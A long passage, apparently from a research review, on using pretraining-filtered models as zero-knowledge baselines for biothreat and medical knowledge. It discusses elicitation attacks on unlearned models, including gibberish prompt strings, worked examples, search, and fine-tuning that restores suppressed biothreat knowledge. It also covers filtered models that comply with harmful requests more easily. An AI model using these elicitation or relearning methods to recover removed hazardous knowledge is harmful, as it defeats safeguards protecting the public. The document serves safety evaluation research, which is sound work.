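A model that does badly closed-book and well open-book lacks the facts but can still read and use them. A filtered model can therefore be a near-zero baseline for stored facts without being one for the ability to use facts supplied in the prompt. An experimenter who calibrates a test on such a model has to decide whether the test measures stored facts or the ability to use supplied ones.

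Confusing them can reverse the conclusion drawn from a test. Suppose the passage raises the unfiltered model from 60% to 92% and the filtered model from 27% to 88% (again invented numbers). The filtered model gains 61 points and the unfiltered one only 32, because the filtered model had more to learn from the passage. Someone who takes a large jump after a small intervention as a sign of hidden knowledge would wrongly conclude that the filtered model had more of it.

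A fairer comparison is the share of the missing score that the passage restores:

share restored = (open-book − closed-book) / (1 − closed-book)

This gives 0.84 for the filtered model and 0.80 for the unfiltered one, so the passage was about equally useful to both. But only the closed-book score can show what either model knew beforehand.

If both scores are low, suppression may have disrupted the model's reading of the subject, as circuit breaking does, or the model may be too weak to use a passage on any subject, or it may not know the words. Testing it on a passage of similar difficulty about an unrelated subject would show whether it is a weak reader in general. Rewriting the original passage in plain language would show whether vocabulary was the obstacle.

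### The "ununlearning" argument

A year before the open-book experiment, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that removing knowledge from a model can't by itself stop the model from using that knowledge. In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger, the model must still know about stripes and size to reason about zebras. A user can then write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

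Shumailov and colleagues call this *ununlearning*, and their definition includes knowledge that the model never learned. If M is the original model, M̂ is the model without the knowledge, and X̂ is a set of questions on the missing subject, the claim is

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

No unlearning method can remove knowledge more thoroughly than never training on it, so if a prompt can supply that knowledge to a never-trained model, better unlearning won't prevent this. For the same reason, even a perfectly filtered model used as a baseline won't score zero if the prompt contains the missing material.

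Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, and their tiger example is convenient because the definition of a tiger combines a few things the model already knows. Many facts in virology can't be conveyed that way. For example, a prompt has to state which mutation appeared in a particular strain. How many questions a prompt helps a model answer beyond its own content depends on how much follows from what the model has kept. If a one-line definition enables a model to answer a hundred questions, most of the information in those answers came from knowledge it already had. In the open-book experiment, by contrast, each abstract mainly supplied the answer to its own question.

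Later responses to the argument mostly concern safety. O'Brien and colleagues accept it and recommend combining filtering with circuit breaking. They add that someone with a search tool could read the dangerous material directly, so a model that only retrieves it offers limited extra help. Rathi and Radford argue that an advanced model would have to reason at length about a subject it had never learned, which would give monitoring systems more chances to notice. Both points may be right, but neither makes a filtered model a zero-knowledge baseline when the prompt supplies the material.

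Shumailov and colleagues count text in the prompt as part of the knowledge available to the model. Greenblatt and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a filtered model that succeeds only when the prompt supplies the knowledge still lacks it. The narrower definition is more useful for calibration because it separates the model's contribution from the prompt's, but applying it requires judging how much each prompt supplies.

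### Grading prompts by what they carry

Most test prompts fall between a bare instruction and a full answer key. The table sorts them by how much information about the subject they can supply.

| Prompt | What it can supply | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | How to lay out the answer | The same instruction for both models |
| Worked examples | Format, vocabulary, the style of right answers, a few facts | The same number of examples from an unrelated subject |
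| Hint | Part of the answer, or a way to reach it | The same hint for both models |
| Reference text | The missing facts | An irrelevant passage of equal length |
| Live search | Anything online, including the answer key | The same test with search switched off |

An instruction to reply with a single letter contains no biology, so if it raises a model's score, the model was probably just having trouble with the format. O'Brien and colleagues also used an attack that automatically searches for a string of tokens that improves a model's answers across many questions. Such strings are usually gibberish and contain few if any facts. On average, the filtered models resisted this attack better than the circuit-broken ones, as one would expect if the filtered models had less knowledge to extract.

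Worked examples are harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues put 16 held-out questions with their answers in the prompt. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model, but above the circuit-broken ones. Sixteen answers are too few to teach much biology, but they can familiarise a model with the terminology and show what right answers in this benchmark usually look like. The filtered models also had higher multiple-choice scores than the circuit-broken ones without the examples, so their higher scores with examples don't prove that they learned more from the examples.

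How much a hint helps depends largely on what the recipient already knows. "Think about how the virus enters the cell" is useful to someone who has studied viral entry and nearly useless to anyone else, but spelling out an abbreviation may reveal the answer to everyone. A hint that helps the unfiltered model but not the filtered one probably works by bringing out knowledge the model already has, while one that helps both equally more likely supplies the knowledge itself.

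Live search is the hardest to control because the experimenter doesn't know in advance what it will add to the prompt. WMDP-Bio is public, so a search could return the questions together with their answers. Rathi and Radford suggest that very capable models might learn a dangerous ability from a few examples they find with a search tool. The experimenter should save everything the tool returns and grade it like any other prompt.

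### Learning a language from a grammar book

A long reference text can contain several kinds of help at once. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues showed this on a large scale in 2023 with *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, which tested models on Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers. Kalamang has almost no presence on the web, so models could have learned very little of it in pretraining. The prompt supplied material from a linguist's grammar, a word list and some translated sentences. The best models' translations were partly correct but worse than those of a person who had studied the same material. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

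Aycock, Stap and colleagues tested the book's translated example sentences separately from the linguist's explanations in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, also from 2024. Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the example sentences rather than the explanations, although grammatical information did help with more directly linguistic tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

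Kalamang is a natural counterpart to a filtered subject, and the result is a reason to be careful when describing what a model learned from its prompt. A model that translates with the book in its prompt may be using the book mainly for its worked examples. Similarly, a filtered model that answers a virology question from a textbook chapter may have followed the chapter's argument or found a solved problem that resembles the question. To find out which, the experimenter has to remove one kind of content at a time from the prompt.

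### Controls for prompt content

The basic control is to give both models the same prompts and compare how much each one gains. Both should also receive an irrelevant passage of the same length, because a long prompt can affect a model's answers regardless of its content. The gain from the content is then

gain = score with the relevant passage − score with the irrelevant passage

A virology passage that doesn't contain the answer controls for length, vocabulary and topic, while a passage about medieval trade controls only for length. If a filtered model improves when given the virology passage, it has benefited from something other than the missing fact.

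Passages with a changed fact are even more informative. If an abstract gives a wrong number and the model repeats it, the answer came from the prompt. If the model gives the true number, it either learned that number in training or worked it out. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues rewrote with altered names and numbers could supply such passages, but the experimenter would need new questions about the altered details.

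For worked examples, as for the latent-space attack, the control is the same number of questions from an unrelated subject such as history. These should resemble the biology questions in length and style, or the comparison can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of how the questions are written.

Open-book tests also need a check for questions that models can answer without the passage. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long texts, first tested three language models on all 1,604 of its questions without the texts, with instructions to abstain if they were unsure. It flagged a question for removal if at least two of the three answered correctly. This makes it more likely that a correct answer in the main test comes from the text. *RECON* warns that the same three models' closed-book scores on the surviving questions are biased downwards, because the selection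 kept mostly questions those models had failed.

That bias would distort a comparison of filtered and unfiltered models. If the experimenter drops every question the unfiltered model can answer closed-book, that model's measured knowledge falls towards the filtered model's, and the difference the test was meant to detect disappears. It would be better to keep all the questions, record which ones each model gets right closed-book, and report its open-book results separately for the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong.

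### Loss masking and full removal

How well a filtered model can use a passage may also depend on whether the token filter used loss masking or removal. A model trained with loss masking minimises

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over the non-target tokens xₜ

The target words drop out of the sum but remain in the context x₁ … xₜ₋₁. Full removal also replaces them with a placeholder in the context.

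Take the sentence "She took ibuprofen, and an hour later she felt well enough to go out." Suppose the filter marks only "ibuprofen". Under masking, the model never learns to produce that word, but it can still use the word to predict that she felt better. Training therefore improves its internal representation of "ibuprofen" wherever this helps it predict the rest of the text. Under removal, the training text shows only that she took something. If a later prompt gives both models a passage about painkillers, the model trained with masking should represent the passage's topic more accurately.

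Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning results fit this explanation. Their largest removal model needed more than four times as many tokens of medical text as their largest masked model to match the unfiltered model's loss on such text. That suggests the masked model had kept something useful, though the advantage might not carry over to reading a passage.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) reports a clearer case in a model trained on molecules written as strings of characters. In this notation, digits mark where a ring of atoms closes. The digits appeared in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them, and it gave the correct closing digit a probability of only 0.0004. Two training steps after the researchers restored the loss on these digits, the probability was 0.36. The model had probably already been tracking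 the open rings and lacked practice in writing the digits.

Masking does not always leave more ability than removal. In their chess experiments, Marosi and Antal either masked the moves that players made when in check or removed whole games that contained a check, keeping the same share of such moves in training. Removing the games delayed the skill of getting out of check only 78 to 87% as much as masking did, even though the model still read the masked moves.

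Models that had never seen a check still learned a great deal from other positions. At the first check in a game, they ranked the player's actual move above all other legal replies 65 to 68% of the time, compared with 68 to 71% for fully trained models.

Vocabulary is one plausible reason for the difference between chess and medicine. Replies to check use the same pieces and squares as every other move, so a model trained without any checks has still been trained on all the symbols it needs. Medicine has thousands of words of its own, and removal may leave many of them out of the training data entirely. Rathi and Radford report that their filtered models could repeat medical words from a question but almost always misused them. If vocabulary is the reason, masking should help most with reading when the target domain has many terms that appear nowhere else.

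The two kinds of baseline may therefore be misread in opposite ways. A masked model can look more ignorant than it is on a test that requires it to write medical words, then do surprisingly well when it only has to read a passage and choose a letter. A removal model may fail the open-book test because it doesn't know the words, and that failure could be mistaken for suppression. To check, the experimenter could give both models each medical passage in two versions, one with the technical terms and one in plain English. If the removal model catches up on the plain version, it was struggling because it didn't know the vocabulary.

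## Differences in general ability between filtered and unfiltered models

A filtered model can also do badly on the target subject because it is slightly weaker overall. Filtering affects training data beyond the target text, and two models trained separately differ somewhat even if their data is the same. A weaker model misreads more questions, and the resulting lower score looks the same as one caused by ignorance of the subject.

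### What else changes in the training data

O'Brien and colleagues used a strict blocklist that removed over 8% of web documents, many of them harmless. Its terms include Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme laboratories commonly use to copy DNA, and Dulbecco's modified Eagle medium, a common liquid for growing cells. Two such terms are enough to remove a document, so the blocklist could easily remove an ordinary cancer paper. The filtered model is therefore trained on less routine laboratory writing as well as less biothreat text.

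The team then has to replace the missing tokens. If the flagged documents were of average length, about 42 billion of the strictly filtered model's 500 billion web tokens were repeats. Repeating them once probably matters little. The replacement documents in the annealing stage, which were also scientific but covered different science, may matter more. Chen and colleagues avoided repetition by drawing their filtered dataset from a larger pool. This gave both models the same number of examples, but the filtered model was trained on documents that the unfiltered one wasn't.

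Removing one subject also gives every other subject a larger share of the training, which could make the filtered model better at them. In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues found that contact predictions for non-viral proteins improved by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points in their two largest models after filtering. But viruses make up less than 1% of the sequences, so the filtered models got very little extra training on other proteins, and this is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. It may partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

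### Filtering or chance?

O'Brien and colleagues trained a model for each combination of their strict and lenient filters and gave each one four general tests. MMLU is the broad exam described earlier, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage, which people can guess only after reading all of it.

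| Web-text filter | Annealing filter | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Strict | Strict | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Strict | Lenient | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| Lenient | Strict | 43.2% | 77.2% | 48.9% | 55.7% |

The filtered models score about the same as the unfiltered models on MMLU and HellaSwag, but as much as 7 points higher on LAMBADA. LAMBADA has about 5,000 passages, so the choice of passages can't explain a difference that large. Either the filtering or random variation between training runs caused it.

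Telling these apart requires knowing how much scores vary between runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Few teams can afford enough runs to measure this. O'Brien and colleagues' models have the same architecture as one in the Pythia suite, and *Pythia* (2023) explains that its team trained only one copy of each model because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a contract worth $476,000, and a single run took about five days on 128 high-end processors.

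*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia suite, bringing it to ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. The largest of the five sizes, according to *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), is 410 million parameters, about one-seventeenth the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models.

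Newer studies used somewhat larger models. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained models of 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters on different random selections of documents. The standard deviation of the average benchmark score was at most 0.56 points across selections and similar across training seeds. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two web corpora. The combined benchmark score differed by 0.012 between the corpora, about three times the standard deviation between seeds, and every run on the better corpus beat every run on the other.

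By these standards, a 7-point difference is too large to be due to chance. However, both papers measured averages over several tests, and scores on a single test can vary much more. LAMBADA scores can also respond to a change in the data. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), training on artificial sequences before ordinary text raised them in all three seeds tried.

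The differences in the table seem to come from the annealing data. The two models with the lenient annealing filter average 4.9 points more on LAMBADA than the two with the strict one, while the choice of web-text filter makes a difference of only 0.3 points. This is weak evidence, because with four models the two lenient ones would rank in the top two one time in six by chance.

Other results cast doubt on whether the filtered models read better at all. In the experiment on multiple-choice practice, O'Brien and colleagues report that the unfiltered model scored 51.9% on LAMBADA before the practice, not 47.1%, and they don't explain the difference. The model with the mixed filter (strict for web text, lenient for annealing) scored 54.1% in both sets of results, so its lead shrinks from 7 points to about 2. After the practice, the two models scored 61.6% and 61.7%. Since practice with exam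 questions raised both scores by 8 to 10 points and removed the gap, the gap probably wasn't a lasting difference in comprehension.

Across the four tests, the mixed-filter model averages 1.8 points more than the unfiltered one, and nearly all of that difference comes from LAMBADA. Anyone who saw only the average might mistakenly conclude that removing virology had made the model generally better.

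Another check would take less compute than new runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests estimating the noise in a benchmark from how much the score moves between the last few checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. O'Brien and colleagues released checkpoints for most of their models, so anyone could do this for LAMBADA. But the estimate could be too low. Their learning rate falls to zero at the end of training, so the last checkpoints should be very similar, and comparing them can't reveal differences that the seed set early in training.

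### Evidence that the differences are small

The best statistical evidence comes from the protein study. An ordinary significance test that finds no difference may simply have too little data, so Maiwald and colleagues used an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. They set the limit at 0.02 nats of loss. A change of that size means that the probability the model gives to the right amino acid changes by a factor of e^0.02, or about 2%, on average. If Δ is the filtered model's loss minus the unfiltered model's, the test has to reject both

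Δ ≥ 0.02 and Δ ≤ −0.02

On 3,000 non-viral proteins it rejected both easily. The measured differences were at most 0.008 nats at any model size.

The test shows that these particular models would also score nearly the same on other non-viral proteins. It can't show that a new pair of models would, because the team trained each model with only one seed, which it lists as a limitation. For a rough comparison, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation of about 0.008 between seeds in the loss of a 300-million-parameter text model, so two such models trained on identical data would typically differ by about 0.012. But the protein result held at five model sizes, each trained separately, and chance is unlikely to have hidden a large effect of filtering every time.

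For text, Rathi and Radford found no loss on exam questions outside biology and medicine. On a set of everyday instructions, their filtered chat models did very slightly worse than the unfiltered one, again with a single seed. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on MMLU, prose or computer code after removing text about weapons. Mathematics scores went up at some filter thresholds and down at others, which looks like noise, because removing weapons text is unlikely to help with mathematics at one threshold and harm it at the next.

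### What average scores can miss

MMLU covers 57 subjects. If they all count equally, a 20-point drop in one would lower a model's average by only about a third of a point. Most general benchmarks also don't test knowledge of laboratory methods, where the blocklist probably did the most accidental damage. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in unpredictable ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

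Such damage matters most when it affects a skill that the target test requires. A virology exam may require the model to follow an experimental procedure or understand a dense abstract. A filtered model with less practice at this would score lower even if it knew as much virology as an unfiltered one, and its history and law scores would not reveal the problem. A test on procedures from an unrelated field, such as soil science, would be a better check.

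### Changes in behaviour

Filtering can also affect how a model responds to further training. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions but answer everyday requests. They repeated this with three seeds and used Claude Sonnet 4 to count refusals on new questions.

The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model and didn't refuse any ordinary requests.

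Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model can do this just by separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is also how they explain its ability to recognise medical text. That could also explain the document-filtered model's trouble. It had seen many medical words in documents that passed the filter, but it may not have known enough medicine to recognise the subject reliably. However, when the models learned to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests.

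A refusal can easily look like ignorance in an elicitation test. If the baseline has had refusal training, the experimenter should count refusals separately from wrong answers on both the target and retained domains.

As mentioned earlier, the token-filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, but the document-filtered model did not. Rathi and Radford ran that test only on models with 61 million parameters, so larger ones might do better. But if an experimenter fine-tunes a token-filtered model to restore only one medical subfield, the model may have trouble keeping that subfield apart from the others.

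### When the removed text is toxic

Filtering may have worse side effects when it removes a kind of behaviour instead of a subject. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Li and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues, that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack through their prompts than unfiltered ones. Both groups speculated that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. Rathi and Radford cite related findings that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity.

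O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one filtered and one unfiltered. The two models did about equally well on the four general benchmarks in the table above, but the filtered model was much more likely to comply with harmful requests when its prompt included examples of compliance, and it was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying.

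O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with their success in biology by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A propensity, such as a tendency to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, doesn't require precise information. A model that has never read an insult still knows the words, and a few examples can show it how to use them. They offer this as a hypothesis, based on a few small models.

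Rathi and Radford's explanation, which is compatible with the previous one, is that a medical filter removes words that appear mainly in medical text, so the model can easily detect the gap, whereas the words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless ones. If either explanation is right, a filtered model is a much poorer baseline for never having learned to be toxic than for never having learned virology.

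### How a weaker baseline misleads

If filtering has made a model worse at reading, its low score on the target subject overstates how much knowledge the filter removed. The model may also need more fine-tuning to catch up, and an experimenter will then overestimate how much target text it takes to teach the subject. If filtering has made the model better at reading, both errors are reversed.

Chance may affect a model's learning speed more than its starting score. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took models from seven pretraining seeds and fine-tuned each with 14 seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalised. The combination of starting weights and data order predicted the outcome, but neither did alone. This may be an extreme case, since most seeds were either clearly good or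 clearly bad. Learning facts about viruses may also depend less on the pretraining seed.

Fine-tuning the same filtered model several times could make the results look more precise than they are. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models four times on the biology papers. The differences between those runs show how much fine-tuning varies, but not how a filtered model pretrained with another seed would have learned.

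Relearning can also damage other abilities. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned filtered 650-million-parameter models on viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered models, loss on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, a larger change than filtering had caused. Experimenters should therefore measure general ability both before and after fine-tuning.

### Controls for general ability

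The most direct control is a placebo model. To train it, the team removes as much text as the real filter did, but on an unrelated subject, and replaces the lost tokens in the same way. Comparing the filtered model with the placebo instead of the unfiltered model cancels out the effects of lost volume and repeated text. The text removed for the placebo should resemble the target text in length, style and difficulty. For a virology filter, geology papers are better than random web pages, because removing them also reduces the model's practice with scientific prose.

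None of the four teams (O'Brien, Rathi and Radford, Maiwald, and Chen and their colleagues) describes a placebo model. The random selections in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* come closest. They suggest that removing random text changes average scores by well under a point, but they can't show the effect of removing a coherent block of science.

Several pretraining seeds would show how much of a difference is luck. If one run's score has a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the difference between two averages of *k* runs each has a standard error of

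σ · √(2/k)

If the standard deviation between seeds (σ) is 0.5 points, the difference between single runs of two models has a standard error of 0.7 points, so a 1-point difference is weak evidence of a real one. Five runs of each model reduce the standard error to about 0.3. Published error bars usually leave out seed variation because they reflect only the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice as large as the error from the choice of questions. None of the four teams reports repeating its pretraining runs with new seeds. Measuring seed variation only at the smallest model size is a reasonable compromise, which *ReScraper* calls common practice, although the variation may be different in larger models.

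Experimenters can match models on retained-domain loss without new training if they have saved checkpoints. If the filtered model predicts ordinary text slightly worse than the finished unfiltered model, they can look for an earlier checkpoint of the unfiltered model with the same loss on ordinary text and compare the two on the target subject. Rathi and Radford did something close to this by plotting medical loss against non-medical loss for all their models, which lets readers compare models with the same non-medical loss. But two models with the same average loss can still have different strengths, and an unfinished model may respond differently to fine-tuning than a finished one.

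The cheapest control is to compare differences between domains. The experimenter subtracts the filtered model's loss of accuracy on a retained subject from its loss on the target subject:

adjusted gap = (U_target − F_target) − (U_retained − F_retained)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unfiltered model scores 62% on virology and 58% on geology, and the filtered model scores 47% and 55%. The raw gap in virology is 15 points. The filtered model also scores 3 points lower in geology, which the filter was not meant to affect, so the adjusted gap is 12 points. If each of the four scores varied independently between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the adjusted gap would have a standard error of 2 points.

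A one-point drop in geology may not be equivalent to a one-point drop in virology, so it can be better to compare the share of above-chance accuracy that the filtered model keeps. Chen and colleagues report their multiple-choice results this way. In the invented example, chance is 25%, and the filtered model keeps 30 of the 33 points above chance in geology, or 91%. If general weakness had the same effect on virology, it would lower the virology score from 62% to 58.6%, and missing knowledge would account for the remaining 11.6-point drop. The two methods give nearly the same result here, but their results can differ more when one test is much harder than the other.

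The choice of retained subject also affects the comparison. Filtering may remove some knowledge of a closely related subject, such as cell biology, and subtracting that loss would hide part of filtering's effect on the target subject. A distant subject, such as law, may not test the skills that filtering damaged.

Published scores allow a rough version of this calculation for O'Brien and colleagues' models. On WMDP-Bio with the guessable questions removed, the strictly filtered model scored 7.6 points below the unfiltered one. It also scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU, which leaves an adjusted gap of 5.9. The model with the mixed filter scored 9.0 points lower on the same WMDP-Bio questions and 0.1 lower on MMLU, for an adjusted gap of 8.9. MMLU includes some biology, so the adjustment probably subtracts slightly too much. Still, general weakness could account for more than a fifth of the strictly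 filtered model's 7.6-point gap. Each model was trained only once, so the 3-point difference between the two adjusted gaps could easily be due to chance.

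## How a flawed baseline distorts tests of hidden knowledge

People usually relearn a forgotten language faster than they first learned it. The relearning test applies this idea to language models. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on text about the target domain, measures its loss or exam score at regular intervals, and plots it against the number of fine-tuning tokens. If the curve quickly reaches the unfiltered model's level, the model probably already had most of the knowledge.

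The number of target-domain tokens it takes to get there is the model's relearning cost:

C(M) = the smallest n for which L(M after n tokens) ≤ L(U)

Suppose the model under test needs 10 million tokens of training to match the unfiltered model's loss on held-out target text. To judge whether that is low, the experimenter has to know how many tokens a model with no knowledge of the subject would need, and usually gets that number from a filtered model. If the number is wrong, the experimenter judges every model against the wrong standard.

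### Suppressed models recover faster

Most of these comparisons use a standard unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. The developer picks a layer near the middle of a trained network and a random direction. Further training then pushes the layer's activity on target text towards that direction, while holding its activity on other text close to what it was:

loss = ‖h(target text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

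Here h is the layer's activity, h₀ is its activity before the treatment, u is the random direction, c sets how far to push, and α sets how much weight to give preserving everything else. The version Glarou and Jaggi use changes only that layer and the two before it. The later layers stay as they were, so the model probably retains much of what it learned, and fine-tuning only has to undo the scrambling.

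Shilov and colleagues ran the test on their Wikipedia models. An unfiltered model treated with RMU returned to its original biology loss after training on 13 million tokens of biology. The model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and the one trained without biology or its neighbouring subjects needed 92 million. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7-billion-token dataset, or about 137 million tokens, so the filtered models needed about two-thirds as much biology as the filter had removed.

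Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, the RMU model again needed the fewest tokens of medical text in fine-tuning, 1.5 times fewer than the document-filtered model, 3 times fewer than the loss-masked one and 13 times fewer than the one with token removal. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model had by far the highest medical loss, so anyone who looked only at starting loss would have concluded that it had the least medical knowledge. Its loss then fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually.

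O'Brien and colleagues got a cleaner separation by fine-tuning their models on text unrelated to the subject. They used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the same settings as for the biology papers. The models suppressed by circuit breaking quickly regained their biothreat knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. General encyclopedia articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models specialist virology, and if they had, the filtered models should have improved too. This test doesn't require an estimate of how fast an ignorant model learns, but it may detect only knowledge that later training has superficially suppressed. A model that picked up some virology in pretraining but never learned to apply it might not improve after training on unrelated text.

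The amount of training a model needs to relearn a subject depends on what is left in its weights, which may not match its training history. Shilov and colleagues' own method, selective gradient masking, trains on all the biology articles, then deletes the part of the network reserved for them. That model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same as the model with the wide filter. Using the test to find out whether the model had ever read about biology would therefore give the wrong answer, though the test might well show correctly whether it still had the knowledge.

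### Filtered models do not share one relearning cost

The experiments agree on the ranking, but the amount of fine-tuning that a filtered model needs differs between them by a factor of thousands.

| Study | Filtered model | Measure | Relearning cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters, no medical documents | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters, no biology articles | Loss on biology articles | 85 to 92 million tokens |
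| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, no biothreat text | Exam questions | Unclear, with a run of 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, no viral proteins | Loss on viral proteins | 12 to 20 hours on an H100 processor |

The protein figure corresponds to 14–24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, each representing one amino acid.

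O'Brien and colleagues write that their filtered models resist 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, which sounds like a lower limit on the training needed for recovery. Maiwald and colleagues describe the same result as recovery taking up to 305 million tokens, which would make it an upper limit. It is safest to treat 305 million tokens as the length of the fine-tuning run.

The smallest number in the table amounts to only two or three training steps, because Glarou and Jaggi's fine-tuning used 40,960 tokens per step. That is too few for the filtered model to have learned medicine. More likely, it caught up so quickly because the loss it had to match was close to its own and depended little on medical knowledge. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, but the test measured loss on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. The filtered model's loss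 on those papers started only 0.21 higher. A model can probably make up that much by learning how such papers are written, with their standard headings, abbreviations and ways of reporting statistics.

Glarou and Jaggi also measured loss on the correct answers to medical questions, and the results support this. In their 521-million-parameter filtered model, this loss started 1.37 above the unfiltered model's. After 0.12 million tokens, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed papers, but the gap on the medical answers had grown to 1.54.

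Shilov and colleagues set a much harder target for the filtered model. Their unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of article used in the test, so a filtered model couldn't catch up just by getting used to the style. O'Brien and colleagues' test was harder in another way, because they fine-tuned on scientific papers and then asked exam questions. The fact needed to answer a question may appear in only a few of those papers.

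The amount of computation the protein models need to recover also depends on how recovery is measured. The 3-billion-parameter model regained its ability to predict the effects of mutations with between 4.8 × 10¹⁸ and 7.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, but it needed two to five times as many to return to its former loss on hidden amino acids.

The filter also affects how many tokens a model needs, even when the subject stays the same. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that their token-removal model needed almost nine times as many tokens as their document-filtered one. Glarou and Jaggi used the same web corpus and the same source of medical papers, but their token-removal model needed only 2.2 times as many. One reason may be that they set their document filter to catch as much as possible. It removed 99% of medical documents in a labelled test, but it also removed more harmless documents than medical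 ones. Their smaller models and different token filter may also have contributed.

Fine-tuning settings also affect the result. Slower training makes a model appear to have less knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used one fixed, fairly low learning rate, whereas Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate and schedule that gave each model the fastest recovery. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, matters too. Glarou and Jaggi's smallest filtered model needed 0.13 million tokens with Muon for both pretraining and fine-tuning, and 0.27 million with AdamW.

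The stopping rule can change the measured amount of text needed for recovery just as much. Learning curves flatten, so a small change in the target loss can mean a large change in the number of tokens needed to reach it. If loss falls by 0.1 each time the amount of text doubles, an experimenter who accepts a loss 0.1 above the unfiltered model's will report half as much text. Precision also depends on how often the experimenter checks. Maiwald and colleagues scored their models only every few hundred steps, and their two smallest filtered models had already recovered by the first check, so they could report only an upper bound for those two.

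The remaining difference may be due to the subject, since viral proteins may take longer to learn than medical prose. But none of these studies compares how much training it takes to relearn two subjects under the same conditions. Shilov and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia experiment with military articles in place of biology, but they do not report how much training relearning took. The effect of model size also differs between studies. Larger models needed less fine-tuning text as a share of their pretraining in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but more in the protein experiments. The amount of training needed for relearning is therefore useful only when the experimenter measures the filtered baseline and the model under test in the same way, and even then the ratio may depend on the measure.

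### Some models cost more than never-trained ones

One might still expect a model never trained on a subject to need the most training to learn it, since a model that knows nothing has everything to learn.

Glarou and Jaggi trained models that do. They began with ordinary pretraining on filtered data. After every 50 steps, their method, DETER, inserts one step on the removed medical documents, but in reverse. Normal training changes the weights to make the next token more probable, and the reversed step makes it less probable. In simplified form, with learning rate η and strength c, the two updates are

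normal: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(ordinary text)

reversed: θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(medical text)

At a billion parameters, the DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model, about 20 times as many as the model with filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, it needed 3 times as many as the filtered model. These amounts are small (2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining), but the ranking is the opposite of what the relearning test assumes. The DETER model had processed medical text during pretraining and the filtered model had processed very little, yet the DETER model appeared to have far less medical knowledge.

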